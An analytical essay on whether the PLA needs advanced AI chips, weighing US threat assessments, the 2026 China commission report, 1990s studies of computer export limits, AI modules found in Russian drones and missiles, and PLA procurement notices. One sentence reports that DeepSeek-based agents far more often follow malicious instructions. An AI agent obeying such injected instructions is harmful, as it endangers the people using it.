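The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 US intelligence organisations and publishes their joint assessment each year. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) lists the president, the cabinet, policymakers and service members as the people the agencies serve. As director, Tulsi Gabbard presented the assessment to Congress, and she told a House committee that the briefing gave the agencies' judgements and not her own opinions (Gabbard, *Opening Statement*, 2026).

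The 2026 edition covers AI and quantum computing under technological challenges, one of three broad categories of threat (Wang, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, 2026). The agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", note that armed forces already use it in combat, and describe China as "the most capable competitor" to the United States (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026).

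"Most capable competitor" is a ranking that China would hold whether it was one month or ten years behind the United States, as long as every other competitor was further back. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads the assessment as treating advanced semiconductors, AI and quantum computing as main components of national power. That view is compatible with almost any chip policy, from a total ban to subsidies for American factories. Lieutenant General James Adams of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, is no more specific in a statement to the House Armed Services Committee. He lists microelectronics and AI among seven fields that are changing the threats to the country, but a licensing officer could not use that list to decide whether to approve the export of an H200 chip.

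The agencies are better at stating how sure they are. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets out their analytic standards, gives a probability range for each common term. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence is separate, and depends on how good the sources are and how well they agree, so an analyst might judge an event likely but have low confidence in that estimate. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements.

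In the 2025 edition, the agencies judged it likely that the PLA was planning to use large language models to create fake news, impersonate people and support attack networks, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. If the analysts use "likely" properly, between 20 and 45 per cent of the statements they describe that way should turn out to be wrong. The judgement is about a plan, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that the PLA can carry the plan out. It also has little bearing on advanced chips, because a unit that wants to write fake news can download a published model and run it on a few servers.

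### The commission of November 2026

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security and to recommend new laws, according to the web page of the commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commission is not an intelligence agency or part of the executive branch, and congressional leaders of both parties choose its members. ChinaTalk interviewed two of them in *The China Commission's Report*. Senator Chuck Schumer appointed one, his former national security adviser Mike Kuiken, and Speaker Mike Johnson appointed the other, Leland Miller, who heads the research firm China Beige Book.

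The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission draws much of its evidence from staff research and public hearings, though in past years its members have also received classified briefings. *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026) is the transcript of one hearing, on China's use of data, where the witnesses included a former FBI agent who now runs a consulting firm. Because the testimony is public, outsiders can read and dispute it, which they cannot do with an intercepted phone call.

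The US commission's report of 18 November 2026 has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from chip factories to finished models. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) quotes the main finding, that China is "seeking to evade U.S. export controls" to get the advanced chips that "underpin its intelligentization drive".

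This finding combines three claims: China evades export controls, it does so to get the most advanced chips, and those chips underpin the PLA's modernisation. There is good evidence of evasion. Prosecutors have brought smuggling cases, and Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that use Nvidia's restricted chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). The evidence of military use is thinner because these projects have many possible customers.

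The word "China" obscures some of this difficulty because it can mean the government, a PLA unit, a smuggler in Shenzhen, or a company that wants to run a shopping assistant. News reports of the finding replaced "China" with China's army or military, which narrows the claim and makes it more alarming. The commission's own example is of Chinese companies using Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres. BIS did not treat such rentals as exports until November 2026, so "evade" covers both smuggling and some conduct that the US government had long regarded as legal.

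Procurement records provide more direct evidence. 吳 (2026), in *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, cites records in which PLA-linked units sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. It also reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently bought H200s and rented compute. The university's purchase is the stronger evidence because it concerns access as well as intent, and the buyer is a named institution with known defence ties.

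Some chips also reached China openly, under licence. Stan reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them. At the price of $25,000 to $60,000 that Allen gave for a leading AI chip in 2025, that would be about 40,000 to 96,000 chips. An assessment of what the PLA can obtain has to count these sales too.

### How much of the compute gap the controls explain

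According to Stan, the commission also called the gap between Chinese and American compute "substantial" and attributed it "largely" to American export controls. It seems safe to accept that the gap is large. AsiaOne's account of the report says that Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan chips trail those of Nvidia and AMD, and Feith gave the Senate an estimate of Huawei's output as 1 to 2 per cent of American computing capacity.

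The cause is harder to establish. The commission lists weaknesses in top-end chipmaking, memory and chipmaking tools, and a dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. American controls have made the first three worse by restricting the sale of factory equipment and high-bandwidth memory. But Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, long before the controls, and Chinese developers would have depended on it anyway. Beijing has also widened the gap itself, by banning its firms from buying Nvidia products in September 2025. To justify the word "largely", the commission needs to estimate how much compute China would have had under free trade, which includes guessing how many Nvidia chips Beijing would have let its companies buy.

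The gap is also between two countries, and does not show that the PLA is short of chips. Beijing can supply the military before civilian developers. The commission's evidence is consistent with either a PLA that is desperate for chips or one that has enough for its current projects but wants better ones.

The commission made 30 recommendations in 2026. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), one would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that a sale does not use up manufacturing and AI capacity that the United States needs, including advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. This would protect American buyers during a shortage, but if supplies became plentiful, an exporter could truthfully certify a sale to China however useful the chips were to the PLA.

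The 2025 proposals had more to do with the military finding. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report that year wanted chip licences for China to move from a presumption of denial to a policy of denial, which would leave officials much less room for exceptions. The commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) also proposes a single body for export controls and sanctions, with real-time intelligence on evasion networks. That would help only if the intelligence agencies are already collecting such information.

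### The "Red Lines" report and absolute capability

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that officials should judge Chinese AI by what it can do rather than by how far China is behind, which is what the commission measures. A system that can run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. Daniel Remler, who previously led AI policy in the office of the State Department's technology envoy, warns that officials who watch only the ranking will become complacent whenever America pulls ahead and lose heart whenever China catches up.

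Remler sorts the risks into three domains. The kinetic domain covers military capabilities, offensive cyber operations and possible help with biological weapons. The cognitive domain covers censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage. The economic-technological domain covers industrial dominance and foreign dependence on Chinese systems. In each domain, harm can come from the Chinese Communist Party using AI directly, or from Chinese models spreading worldwide and other people misusing them or coming to rely on them. The evidence comes from an assessment of systems from seven Chinese developers, interviews with experts and a roundtable.

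Remler's measure can lead to a different conclusion about the same export control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model to break into power companies' networks takes 8,000 chips today, that a Chinese developer has 1,000, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. The developer can train the model after three years, even if it never gets another chip and American companies own a hundred times as many by then. The control would still be working by the commission's measure, because the gap kept growing. Under Remler's measure, the control delayed the model by three years, and the value of that delay depends on whether the power companies used it to repair their networks.

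A gap in compute also does not necessarily produce an equal gap in model performance. In February 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5, which works with Huawei chips, though Zhipu may not have trained it on them. According to Remler, it scored just behind the American models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding benchmarks. Distillation may partly explain this. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a better model's answers and so gets some of its abilities at much lower cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, chip controls will hold back Chinese models less than the difference in compute would suggest.

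Remler reports in "Red Lines" that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is not evidence of Chinese strength, since it endangers anyone who uses the agents, including the PLA if it used them. Remler also concludes that no Chinese company can refuse the party, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to assist intelligence work. That is probably true, but the law does not show that companies have actually given such help, and Remler concedes that practical friction slows the PLA's adoption of civilian AI.

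An absolute standard requires somebody to test each new model against it soon after its release. Remler found that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months late, and recommends that it publish an assessment within 72 hours of a model's release.

### Secret evidence

A long-standing complaint about official threat assessments is that outsiders cannot check them. The House report on Chinese models, for example, has a classified annex, and its public annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force takes up less than a page. Readers therefore have to trust the committee on how close the company is to the force.

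Defenders reply that people with security clearances do check the evidence, and that publishing it would show Beijing how the agencies got it. The second claim is plainly true, but Iraq is the standard reason for doubting the first. In October 2002 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Members of Congress could read the classified version, which recorded dissent from some agencies, but the public version left out much of the doubt. An unclassified summary can therefore present a judgement as more certain than the classified version does, and readers of the public reports on China cannot tell when this has happened.

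For chips the problem is smaller than it was for Iraq, because much of the evidence is public, including court filings, company accounts and procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), for instance, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposal to learn the PLA's "priorities and ambitions". But these sources provide much better evidence of what the PLA wants and buys than of how it uses the chips, so a secret source would be most useful for learning about their use.

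### Reasons to stress danger

Another complaint is that the assessors have reasons to overstate threats. The Pentagon's budget depends partly on how dangerous China looks. Congress told the commission to look for security risks in trade, and a body given that task is likely to report some. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the commission as "generally hardline" and says it typically calls for relatively aggressive action. Analysts also have a personal reason to err on the side of warning, because missing an attack can lead to an inquiry, while few people remember a warning that came to nothing. Outside bodies have interests too. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports work on the dangers of AI, paid for "Red Lines", although the Center for a New American Security states that it keeps full editorial control.

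If these motives decided the results, the assessments would nearly always err upwards, and they do not. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment judged that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". The Washington Times (2026) set this against warnings by American commanders that China had ordered its forces to be ready by that year. (Both statements can be true, since an army can prepare for a war that its leaders have not decided to fight.)

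The Pentagon has also underestimated China's nuclear buildup. In 2020 it put China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads and expected it to at least double over the next decade, but by 2023 its estimate was already more than 500. Independent researchers had meanwhile found new missile silos in commercial satellite images, so outsiders could confirm at least the direction of the change. Nobody outside government has an equally good way to check estimates of the PLA's computing.

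In April 2024 the Netherlands' military intelligence service, the MIVD, reported that Chinese spies had targeted the Dutch semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces. The assessment is useful because the Netherlands has a commercial reason to play down the danger. Export controls on chipmaking equipment reduce the sales of ASML, a Dutch company. Intelligence services have their own reasons to warn of spies, so the finding isn't free of bias, but it is hard to attribute to American rivalry with China. The finding concerns the knowledge needed to make chips and does not show that the PLA needs Nvidia's processors.

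Political priorities can also cause an assessment to understate a threat. In 2025 the agencies warned about Chinese language models that write fake news, but Defense One points out that the 2026 edition omits disinformation. The PLA had not necessarily lost interest in the subject, so a change of emphasis between editions may not reflect a change in the threat.

### Ambition and capability

The most serious complaint, at least for chips, is that readers and sometimes authors take a statement of ambition as proof of ability. Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China must master core AI technologies. The speech is strong evidence of what Xi wants, and indirect evidence that China had not yet mastered these technologies, since leaders seldom set goals they have already reached.

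A confirmed military use can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek's models have become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its healthcare, according to an analysis cited by The Cipher Brief. This is military adoption of a civilian company's AI, but using it in hospitals is very different from using it to choose targets. A simple count of the PLA's uses of DeepSeek would give both the same weight.

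Defenders of the official assessments reasonably reply that a government would be too late to withhold advanced chips if it waited until the PLA had shown what it could do with them. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and chips keep working for years after their sale. Export controls therefore have to rest partly on forecasts, and a rival's stated aims are a sensible starting point.

The reply justifies using ambition as evidence, but officials still have to ask whether the PLA can get the chips and whether more of them would change what it can do. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the danger begins once Chinese models are "good enough". His warning complicates the case for denial, because if a good-enough model is all the PLA needs, and Chinese developers can train one with the chips they have, the compute gap the commission describes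 may do little to limit the PLA.

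## Studies of the chips that weapons and military tasks need

Decades before AI chips were sold, American officials tried to set export limits on computers by working out how much computing power particular military tasks require. The same question applies to the present rules, because denying the PLA Nvidia's H200 matters only if there is some task it can't do, or does much worse, with the chips it has.

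### The Bucy report

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by an advisory panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, concluded that the government was spending too much effort on controlling products. It is usually called the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. The panel's four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include chips. All four decided that a country gains most from learning how to design and manufacture things, and that every other consideration was secondary.

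The panel ranked 17 ways of passing technology to another country by how effective they are. Factories that a foreign supplier builds and hands over ready to run ranked highest, along with licences that include extensive teaching. Product sales and trade exhibits ranked near the bottom, because a buyer who takes a product apart rarely learns how to make it. The panel also singled out "keystone" equipment, the one machine a buyer still needs to complete a production line. The machines that print circuit patterns on silicon fit that description well, so by this reasoning controls on chipmaking tools matter more than controls on chips.

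For finished products, the panel wanted officials to judge what a product lets its user do, and to give much less weight to the buyer's stated intentions. It had good reason to distrust such statements about computers. Sellers of large computers to communist countries sometimes had to keep staff on site and file detailed monthly reports on how the customer used the machine. But this required sellers to report on their own customers, and a commercial computer could do weapons work unnoticed.

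The panel judged a control by the lead time it preserved. When two countries are improving the same technology in small steps, the gap narrows whatever exporters do, so the panel advised officials to compare what the buyer gains now with what it would soon have anyway. When the United States has made a sudden advance, the panel advised withholding every key element of it. The first rule resembles the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, and the second resembles the policy he put in its place.

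The Bucy report's criteria are hard to apply to AI chips. Buying an H100 doesn't teach the buyer how to make one, which suggests allowing the sale. But the panel also asked whether a product has significant military utility in itself, and a buyer can put 10,000 H100s to use immediately. To decide whether to allow the sale, officials have to know how much computing a military task needs, and the panel gave them no method for finding out.

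### A limit between two bounds

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, supplied a method. The Commerce and Defense departments had sponsored the study, which Stanford University published, to help them decide which computers to control after the Cold War. It starts from three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers.
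2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems.
3. Governments can effectively control the computers.

There is no reason for a control if either of the first two premises is false, and no way to enforce one if the third is false.

The export rules of the time measured computers in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP today, this was a peak speed adjusted for the length of the numbers being processed. The study looked for two values on this scale.

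The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that a country of concern can get despite export controls, either because it makes the computer itself or because too many are in circulation to control. Cray supercomputers were easy to control because Cray sold few of them, dealt with each buyer directly and helped install and run the machines. Makers of powerful workstations, by contrast, sold thousands through dealers and often did not know where they ended up. Goodman and colleagues assumed that governments lose control of a powerful workstation model about two years after it goes on sale.

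The upper bound is the minimum computing power needed for the important military tasks just above the lower bound. A higher limit would allow exports of the computers those tasks require.

The upper bound was much harder to find. The authors had data on about 700 Defense Department applications, but most of the records showed which computers people were using or wanted to have. So they asked engineers for the least powerful machine that would do the job. Engineers always want a faster computer and found the question difficult, and the authors admit that the answers may be rather subjective. Some of the answers, in Mtops, were:

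| Task | Computer in use | Smallest that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Designing the F-22 fighter | 958 | probably 189 |
| Designing a candidate for the next strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Military weather forecasts with 45-kilometre detail | 10,625 | over 10,000 |

Treating the computer in use as the requirement would have overestimated the F-117A's computing needs by a factor of more than 200. The study dates the aircraft's design to 1978–1980 and names an IBM 3090 as the computer, but IBM did not announce that model until 1985, so either the dates or the model must be wrong. The 0.8 figure comes from a separate estimate by Lockheed's scientists, for a different machine. The study describes advanced composite materials as a greater obstacle to building a stealth aircraft than computers.

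The weather forecast is different because it has a deadline. A five-day forecast is worthless if it takes six days to compute, whereas a wing design is still useful if it takes two weeks instead of one. Deadlines are the main reason some tasks have a strict minimum for computing performance.

### What happens when the bounds cross

Goodman and colleagues found a group of important tasks that started at about 7,000 Mtops, including the development of sonar sensors and some kinds of radar imaging. Another group started at about 10,000 and included military weather forecasting. Their estimates of the lower bound give the following room for a limit:

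| Year | Lower bound | Next group of tasks | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200 to 7,000 |
| 1996 (projected) | 4,800 | 7,000 | 4,800 to 7,000 |
| 1997 (projected) | 7,600 | 10,000 | 7,600 to 10,000 |

In 1995 a limit of 6,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) made sense. A limit of 3,000 would have covered computers that any determined buyer could get from a dealer, and a limit of 8,000 would have released computers suitable for sonar work. By 1997 the limit of 6,000 would be useless, because buyers could get computers of 7,600 Mtops anyway. Those computers would be powerful enough for sonar work, so no other limit could keep buyers from doing it either. Officials would have to stop trying to prevent that work and ask whether the tasks that needed 10,000 Mtops justified a control by themselves.

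The study projected that the lower bound would exceed 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade, passing the level needed for weather forecasting too. If no important task remained above the lower bound, there would be no valid limit. But new tasks that need more computing power can also appear. The Navy was developing sonar arrays that would need at least 120,000 Mtops to process their signals in real time, more than almost any computer of 1995 could provide. So when the lower bound passes what a task needs, the case for protecting that task ends, but the case for the whole control ends only if no more demanding task has taken its place.

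The government followed the study only in part. In January 1996 it set a limit of 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, and 2,000 for military buyers. *Export Controls* (1998), from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports that officials could not explain the 2,000 limit. That limit was well below the level the study had called uncontrollable.

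GAO also criticised the study itself for offering no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were beyond control. GAO's own enquiries suggested that Russia and China could not readily buy anything above 2,000 Mtops from foreign makers without restrictions. The criticism of the evidence is fair, but it does not refute the conclusion, because the study was mainly concerned with American computers leaking through resellers. Exporters had illegally sent 17 American computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

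The more serious gap concerned the second premise. The departments had asked the authors to assess how countries of concern could use such computers, but the authors described only American uses because the government did not systematically collect information about foreign ones. According to GAO, the government then changed the limits without doing its own threat analysis.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military applications, but few that were extremely important, within a rival's abilities and dependent on computers that governments could still control. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, announced that the predictions of 1995 had proved correct, but it cited one about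 computers above 2,000 Mtops. That was a much easier test than the 7,500 Mtops forecast for late 1996 or 1997.

Clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share a task over a network, then raised the lower bound very quickly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts, when the limit for China and Russia was 28,000. The 1998 study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of 28,000 Mtops or less. The president's report to Congress on the new limit mentioned only 22 applications, and officials had chosen 28,000 because a mass-market computer of 26,000 was due within months. They were raising the limit to keep up with the lower bound and no longer seriously checking the upper one. GAO called the control system ineffective.

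A cluster's peak speed overstates its useful performance, though. In a test that Goodman and colleagues describe, a weather model ran four times slower on a cluster of up to 16 workstations than on a single Cray processor, and adding machines beyond the eighth did little to speed it up. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. A country with a 70,000-Mtops cluster therefore could not do everything that it could with a single computer of that speed.

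The cluster problem is greater with AI chips, because manufacturers design them to work together by the thousands. A limit on the speed of each chip holds a buyer back only if the buyer can't get enough slower chips or can't connect them well.

### Chips recovered from Russian weapons

Investigators in Ukraine can find out more directly what weapons need by opening them. The best-known study is *Silicon Lifeline* (August 2022), by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. RUSI and its partners examined 27 Russian systems that Ukrainian forces had captured or that Russia had fired, including cruise missiles, communications systems and electronic warfare equipment.

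Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022) reports that at least 450 different foreign-made components were found in the weapons, and that 317 of these, about 70 per cent, appeared to come from American companies. The others came from companies in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and several European countries. Two firms, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, made nearly a quarter of the Western components, according to HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022).

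These are counts of different parts, so they do not show how many American chips a missile contains or which ones it needs to fly. The maker's mark on a chip also does not show who sold it to Russia. Since the weapons came from the first months of the war, Russia had probably built nearly all of them before the 2022 sanctions, when it could still buy many of the parts legally.

Many of the parts were also ordinary. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022) notes that export controls did not cover these components, which household goods such as microwaves also contain. RUSI still thought the right policies could make the damage to Russia's military capability permanent. In August 2026, while examining a new Russian missile, Ukraine's military intelligence service judged that Russia still could not fully replace foreign high-tech parts. RUSI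 was right that Russia depended on foreign chips, but it overestimated how well other countries could withhold them.

### AI processors in drones and a missile

Chips recently found in weapons include processors that can run AI models. Nvidia's Jetson is a family of small computer modules for robots, cameras and similar machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that a Jetson module lets the Lancet-3 drone seek and track objects by itself.

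In 2025 Ukrainian specialists found a newer version, the Jetson Orin, in a drone called the V2U. The module was inside a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, the drone has only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite signals unreliable, and presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored terrain photographs. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes the MS001, another drone with a Jetson Orin. It is a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed and reportedly identifies targets by itself.

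Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026) reports that the module was found in a cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, in August 2026. This find is better evidence about access than the parts in the RUSI study, because the module is too new to have come from an old stockpile. Nvidia ended direct sales to Russia in 2022, and OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that this model, the Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory, came out a year later, so Russia must have obtained it after the cut-off. Nvidia says that many resellers offer used Jetsons.

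The date does not show how many modules Russia has. A few carried in a suitcase would be enough for a test series of missiles, but an army that wants to put one in every drone needs a steady supply. ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) makes clear that Ukrainian intelligence publishes its finds partly to persuade other countries to tighten sanctions. Outsiders can identify the part from the published photographs, but they cannot easily check how well the missile recognises a target.

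The Jetson is also far below the limits in the American rules for AI chips. Nvidia originally quoted 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second for this version, a figure that assumes sparsity and so has to be halved. That makes its TPP

100 ÷ 2 × 8 = 400,

or about a fortieth of an H100's. The lowest TPP threshold for data-centre chips is 1,600. Sanctions on Russia cover the module, but the chip rules for China would not restrict it even if Nvidia sold it for data centres. The finds in Ukraine are good evidence that a country under heavy sanctions can still get small AI processors. They are weak evidence about whether it could get thousands of H100s, which are larger, much more expensive and of little use unless the buyer has many of them.

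### The objection that weapons run on older chips

Chinese analysts often object that weapons do not need advanced chips. They cite military parts made with 45- and 28-nanometre processes, which leading chipmakers introduced around 2007 and 2011. Chinese factories can now run these processes themselves. If the PLA needs nothing more advanced, a ban on the H200 costs American companies money without affecting Chinese missiles.

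The objection is right for most weapons, which don't need advanced chips. A missile stays in service for decades, so its designers want parts that they can keep buying. They also have to test every part for heat and vibration, and they are reluctant to repeat those tests for a newer chip. Steering a missile towards fixed coordinates takes little computing. The microwave parts in Russian cruise missiles support this view, and so does the F-117A, which engineers could have designed on a computer far slower than a modern phone.

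This is less true of weapons that have to analyse images. The Jetson Orin's processor is made with an 8-nanometre process, which is much more advanced than a 28-nanometre one. Chips with smaller transistors do more work per watt, which matters greatly on a drone with a small battery. Work per watt also mattered on larger aircraft in 1995. Goodman and colleagues put the F-22's onboard computers at about 9,000 Mtops, twice the lower bound at the time, and expected one planned reconnaissance drone to need 16,000 to 20,000. The designers couldn't use a cluster of cheap workstations because the aircraft had no room for one and could supply only a few kilowatts.

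Some weapons do benefit from fairly new chips, but these are small, efficient processors that the limits on data-centre chips mostly don't cover. Showing that drones carry modern processors therefore does little to support the limits. The objection to the limits fails instead because armed forces also use computers on the ground.

### Simulating nuclear and hypersonic weapons

Nuclear weapons were the traditional reason for controlling computers, but designing them took less computing power than most people assumed. The designers of the first bombs had only mechanical calculators. Goodman and colleagues judged that a country could design a first-generation weapon with less than 1,500 Mtops. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 Mtops and data from nuclear tests, and without the data no computer of the day was likely to be enough. A good desktop processor now performs several hundred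 billion operations a second on long numbers, which is very roughly several hundred thousand Mtops. Because the minimum for a given problem does not rise, chip controls can no longer deny a country the minimum computing power for designing nuclear weapons.

The case is stronger for countries that already have nuclear weapons but no longer test them, because they rely on simulation to find out whether old warheads still work and how a changed design would behave. According to GAO's 1998 report, the Energy Department concluded that high-performance computers would have the greatest potential impact on China's nuclear programme, particularly under a test ban. China last tested a nuclear weapon in 1996, after far fewer tests than the United States. Goodman and colleagues thought that maintaining confidence in a stockpile by simulation required the most powerful computers available, but that other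 countries could use simpler safety measures that need much less computing.

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and their designers have to calculate how air flows and heats up around them. The usual method divides the air into a grid of small cells and calculates the changes in each cell over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many cells and generally requires time steps half as long, so the computation grows sixteenfold. A laboratory whose computer is 16 times slower can therefore run the same problem at half the resolution, or wait 16 times as long for the full result. It can also do more tests in wind tunnels, so a slower computer delays the weapon and may make it worse but rarely prevents its development.

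There is good evidence that Chinese weapons researchers use powerful computers. For example, processors from the chip designer Phytium reportedly went into a supercomputer for hypersonic research. Simulating nuclear stockpiles clearly needs a lot of computing, and designing hypersonic weapons likely does too, but nobody has shown that either depends on advanced AI chips such as the H200. These simulations usually use 64-bit numbers, while AI chips devote most of their circuitry to shorter ones. By 2021, China had also reportedly built two of the world's fastest supercomputers around processors of its own design.

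### Intelligence analysis and decision support

Intelligence work often has a deadline, since a satellite picture of a missile launcher loses its value once the launcher moves. Goodman and colleagues found that nearly all the operational military tasks they examined needed at least 7,000 Mtops, mainly because commanders wanted results in real time. Parallel computers had cut the time for one kind of radar image from hours to tens of minutes.

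Slower chips can meet a deadline if the work is easy to divide. An agency with a million intercepted messages can give 1,000 messages to each of 1,000 chips, and the chips hardly have to communicate. If the chips are half as fast, the agency needs 2,000 of them to finish in the same time. Breaking a code by trying every possible key can be divided in the same way, which is why Goodman and colleagues concluded that codebreaking of this kind could no longer justify computer controls. Kumar's argument that a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them therefore holds well on the ground, but less well aboard an aircraft, which has little room for extra chips.

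Decision support means software that helps commanders follow a battle and compare plans. In 1995 the systems in use ran on workstations of 100 to 1,000 Mtops, although simulations of the battle needed more than 8,000. Much also depends on software. During the build-up to the Gulf War in late 1990, the US military's communications network could not cope with the traffic, but by the ground attack in February 1991 it was working efficiently without any hardware upgrade.

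A large language model that drafts plans for a headquarters probably needs data-centre chips, and H20s can run one well enough for a limited number of officers. If an older server takes thirty seconds to answer instead of ten, a staff that plans over several hours will barely notice, although an air defence crew would. No published study shows that decision support requires the newest chips.

### Training models

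The need for advanced chips is easiest to show for training large general models. Chips can process a pile of messages separately, but in training they have to exchange results constantly. A developer who replaces 10,000 fast chips with 40,000 slow ones has to connect four times as many, and the chips spend more of their time waiting for each other. The shortages that Chinese AI companies describe are consistent with this. Even here "need" is a little too strong, since a developer can train more slowly or settle for a smaller model, but a long delay is a real loss when leading models are out of date within months.

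Military models are often much smaller. A Jetson Orin NX has 16 gigabytes of memory, and a weight stored as an 8-bit number takes up one byte, so the module cannot hold a model of more than about 16 billion weights. Models that pick out vehicles in a camera image usually have fewer than a few hundred million. A laboratory can train one of those in days on a single server, and it could do so with chips several years old. It needs good pictures of the targets more than it needs H200s. (A large model can help by labelling the pictures, but the laboratory could download one for that.)

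How much the PLA needs the newest chips depends on which models it wants to train and whether it has to train them itself. It would need tens of thousands of advanced chips to train its own general model equal to the best American ones. It would need far fewer to adapt a published Chinese model to military documents, since adjusting a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing used to produce it.

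Goodman and colleagues got their upper bound by asking American engineers to name the least powerful computer that would be enough. There seems to be no published equivalent for military AI, although the Pentagon could ask the teams that run its own programmes the same question. Without such answers, analysts have to rely on what armies buy or try to buy. PLA units have asked for A100s and H100s, but those requests don't show that they need chips that powerful. The designers of the F-117A had a computer more than 200 times as powerful as the one they needed.

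## Chinese military procurement records

The PLA publishes many of its purchase notices online so that companies can bid. Some notices name the American chip the buyer wants, which makes them the most direct public evidence of the PLA's demand for such chips. Most of the research on these notices comes from four American organisations: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University; the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank; C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade; and WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses.

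### How researchers find and sort the notices

A single purchase can produce several documents. A PLA unit may first announce that it intends to buy something, then invite bids or price quotations, and finally publish an award notice that names the winner. Probasco and colleagues use the term request for proposal (RFP) for everything before the award. An RFP usually describes the goods in more detail than an award notice does. The notice is better evidence of access because a supplier has agreed to provide the goods, but neither document records a delivery.

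*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so researchers need a way to filter them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes CSET's method, which uses two lists of Chinese keywords to help identify AI projects. A project title containing "graphics processor", "drone" or "server" counts towards AI, and one containing "hospital", "canteen" or "classroom" counts against it. Language models help with the rest of the sorting and extract prices and bidders. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou checked a subset by hand.

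This filter is rather loose. The AI list includes "data" and "software", and the other list includes "equipment", so a title about server equipment could match both. CSET's definition of AI also includes virtual reality and logistics systems. A large number of "AI-related" notices is therefore weak evidence of demand for data-centre chips.

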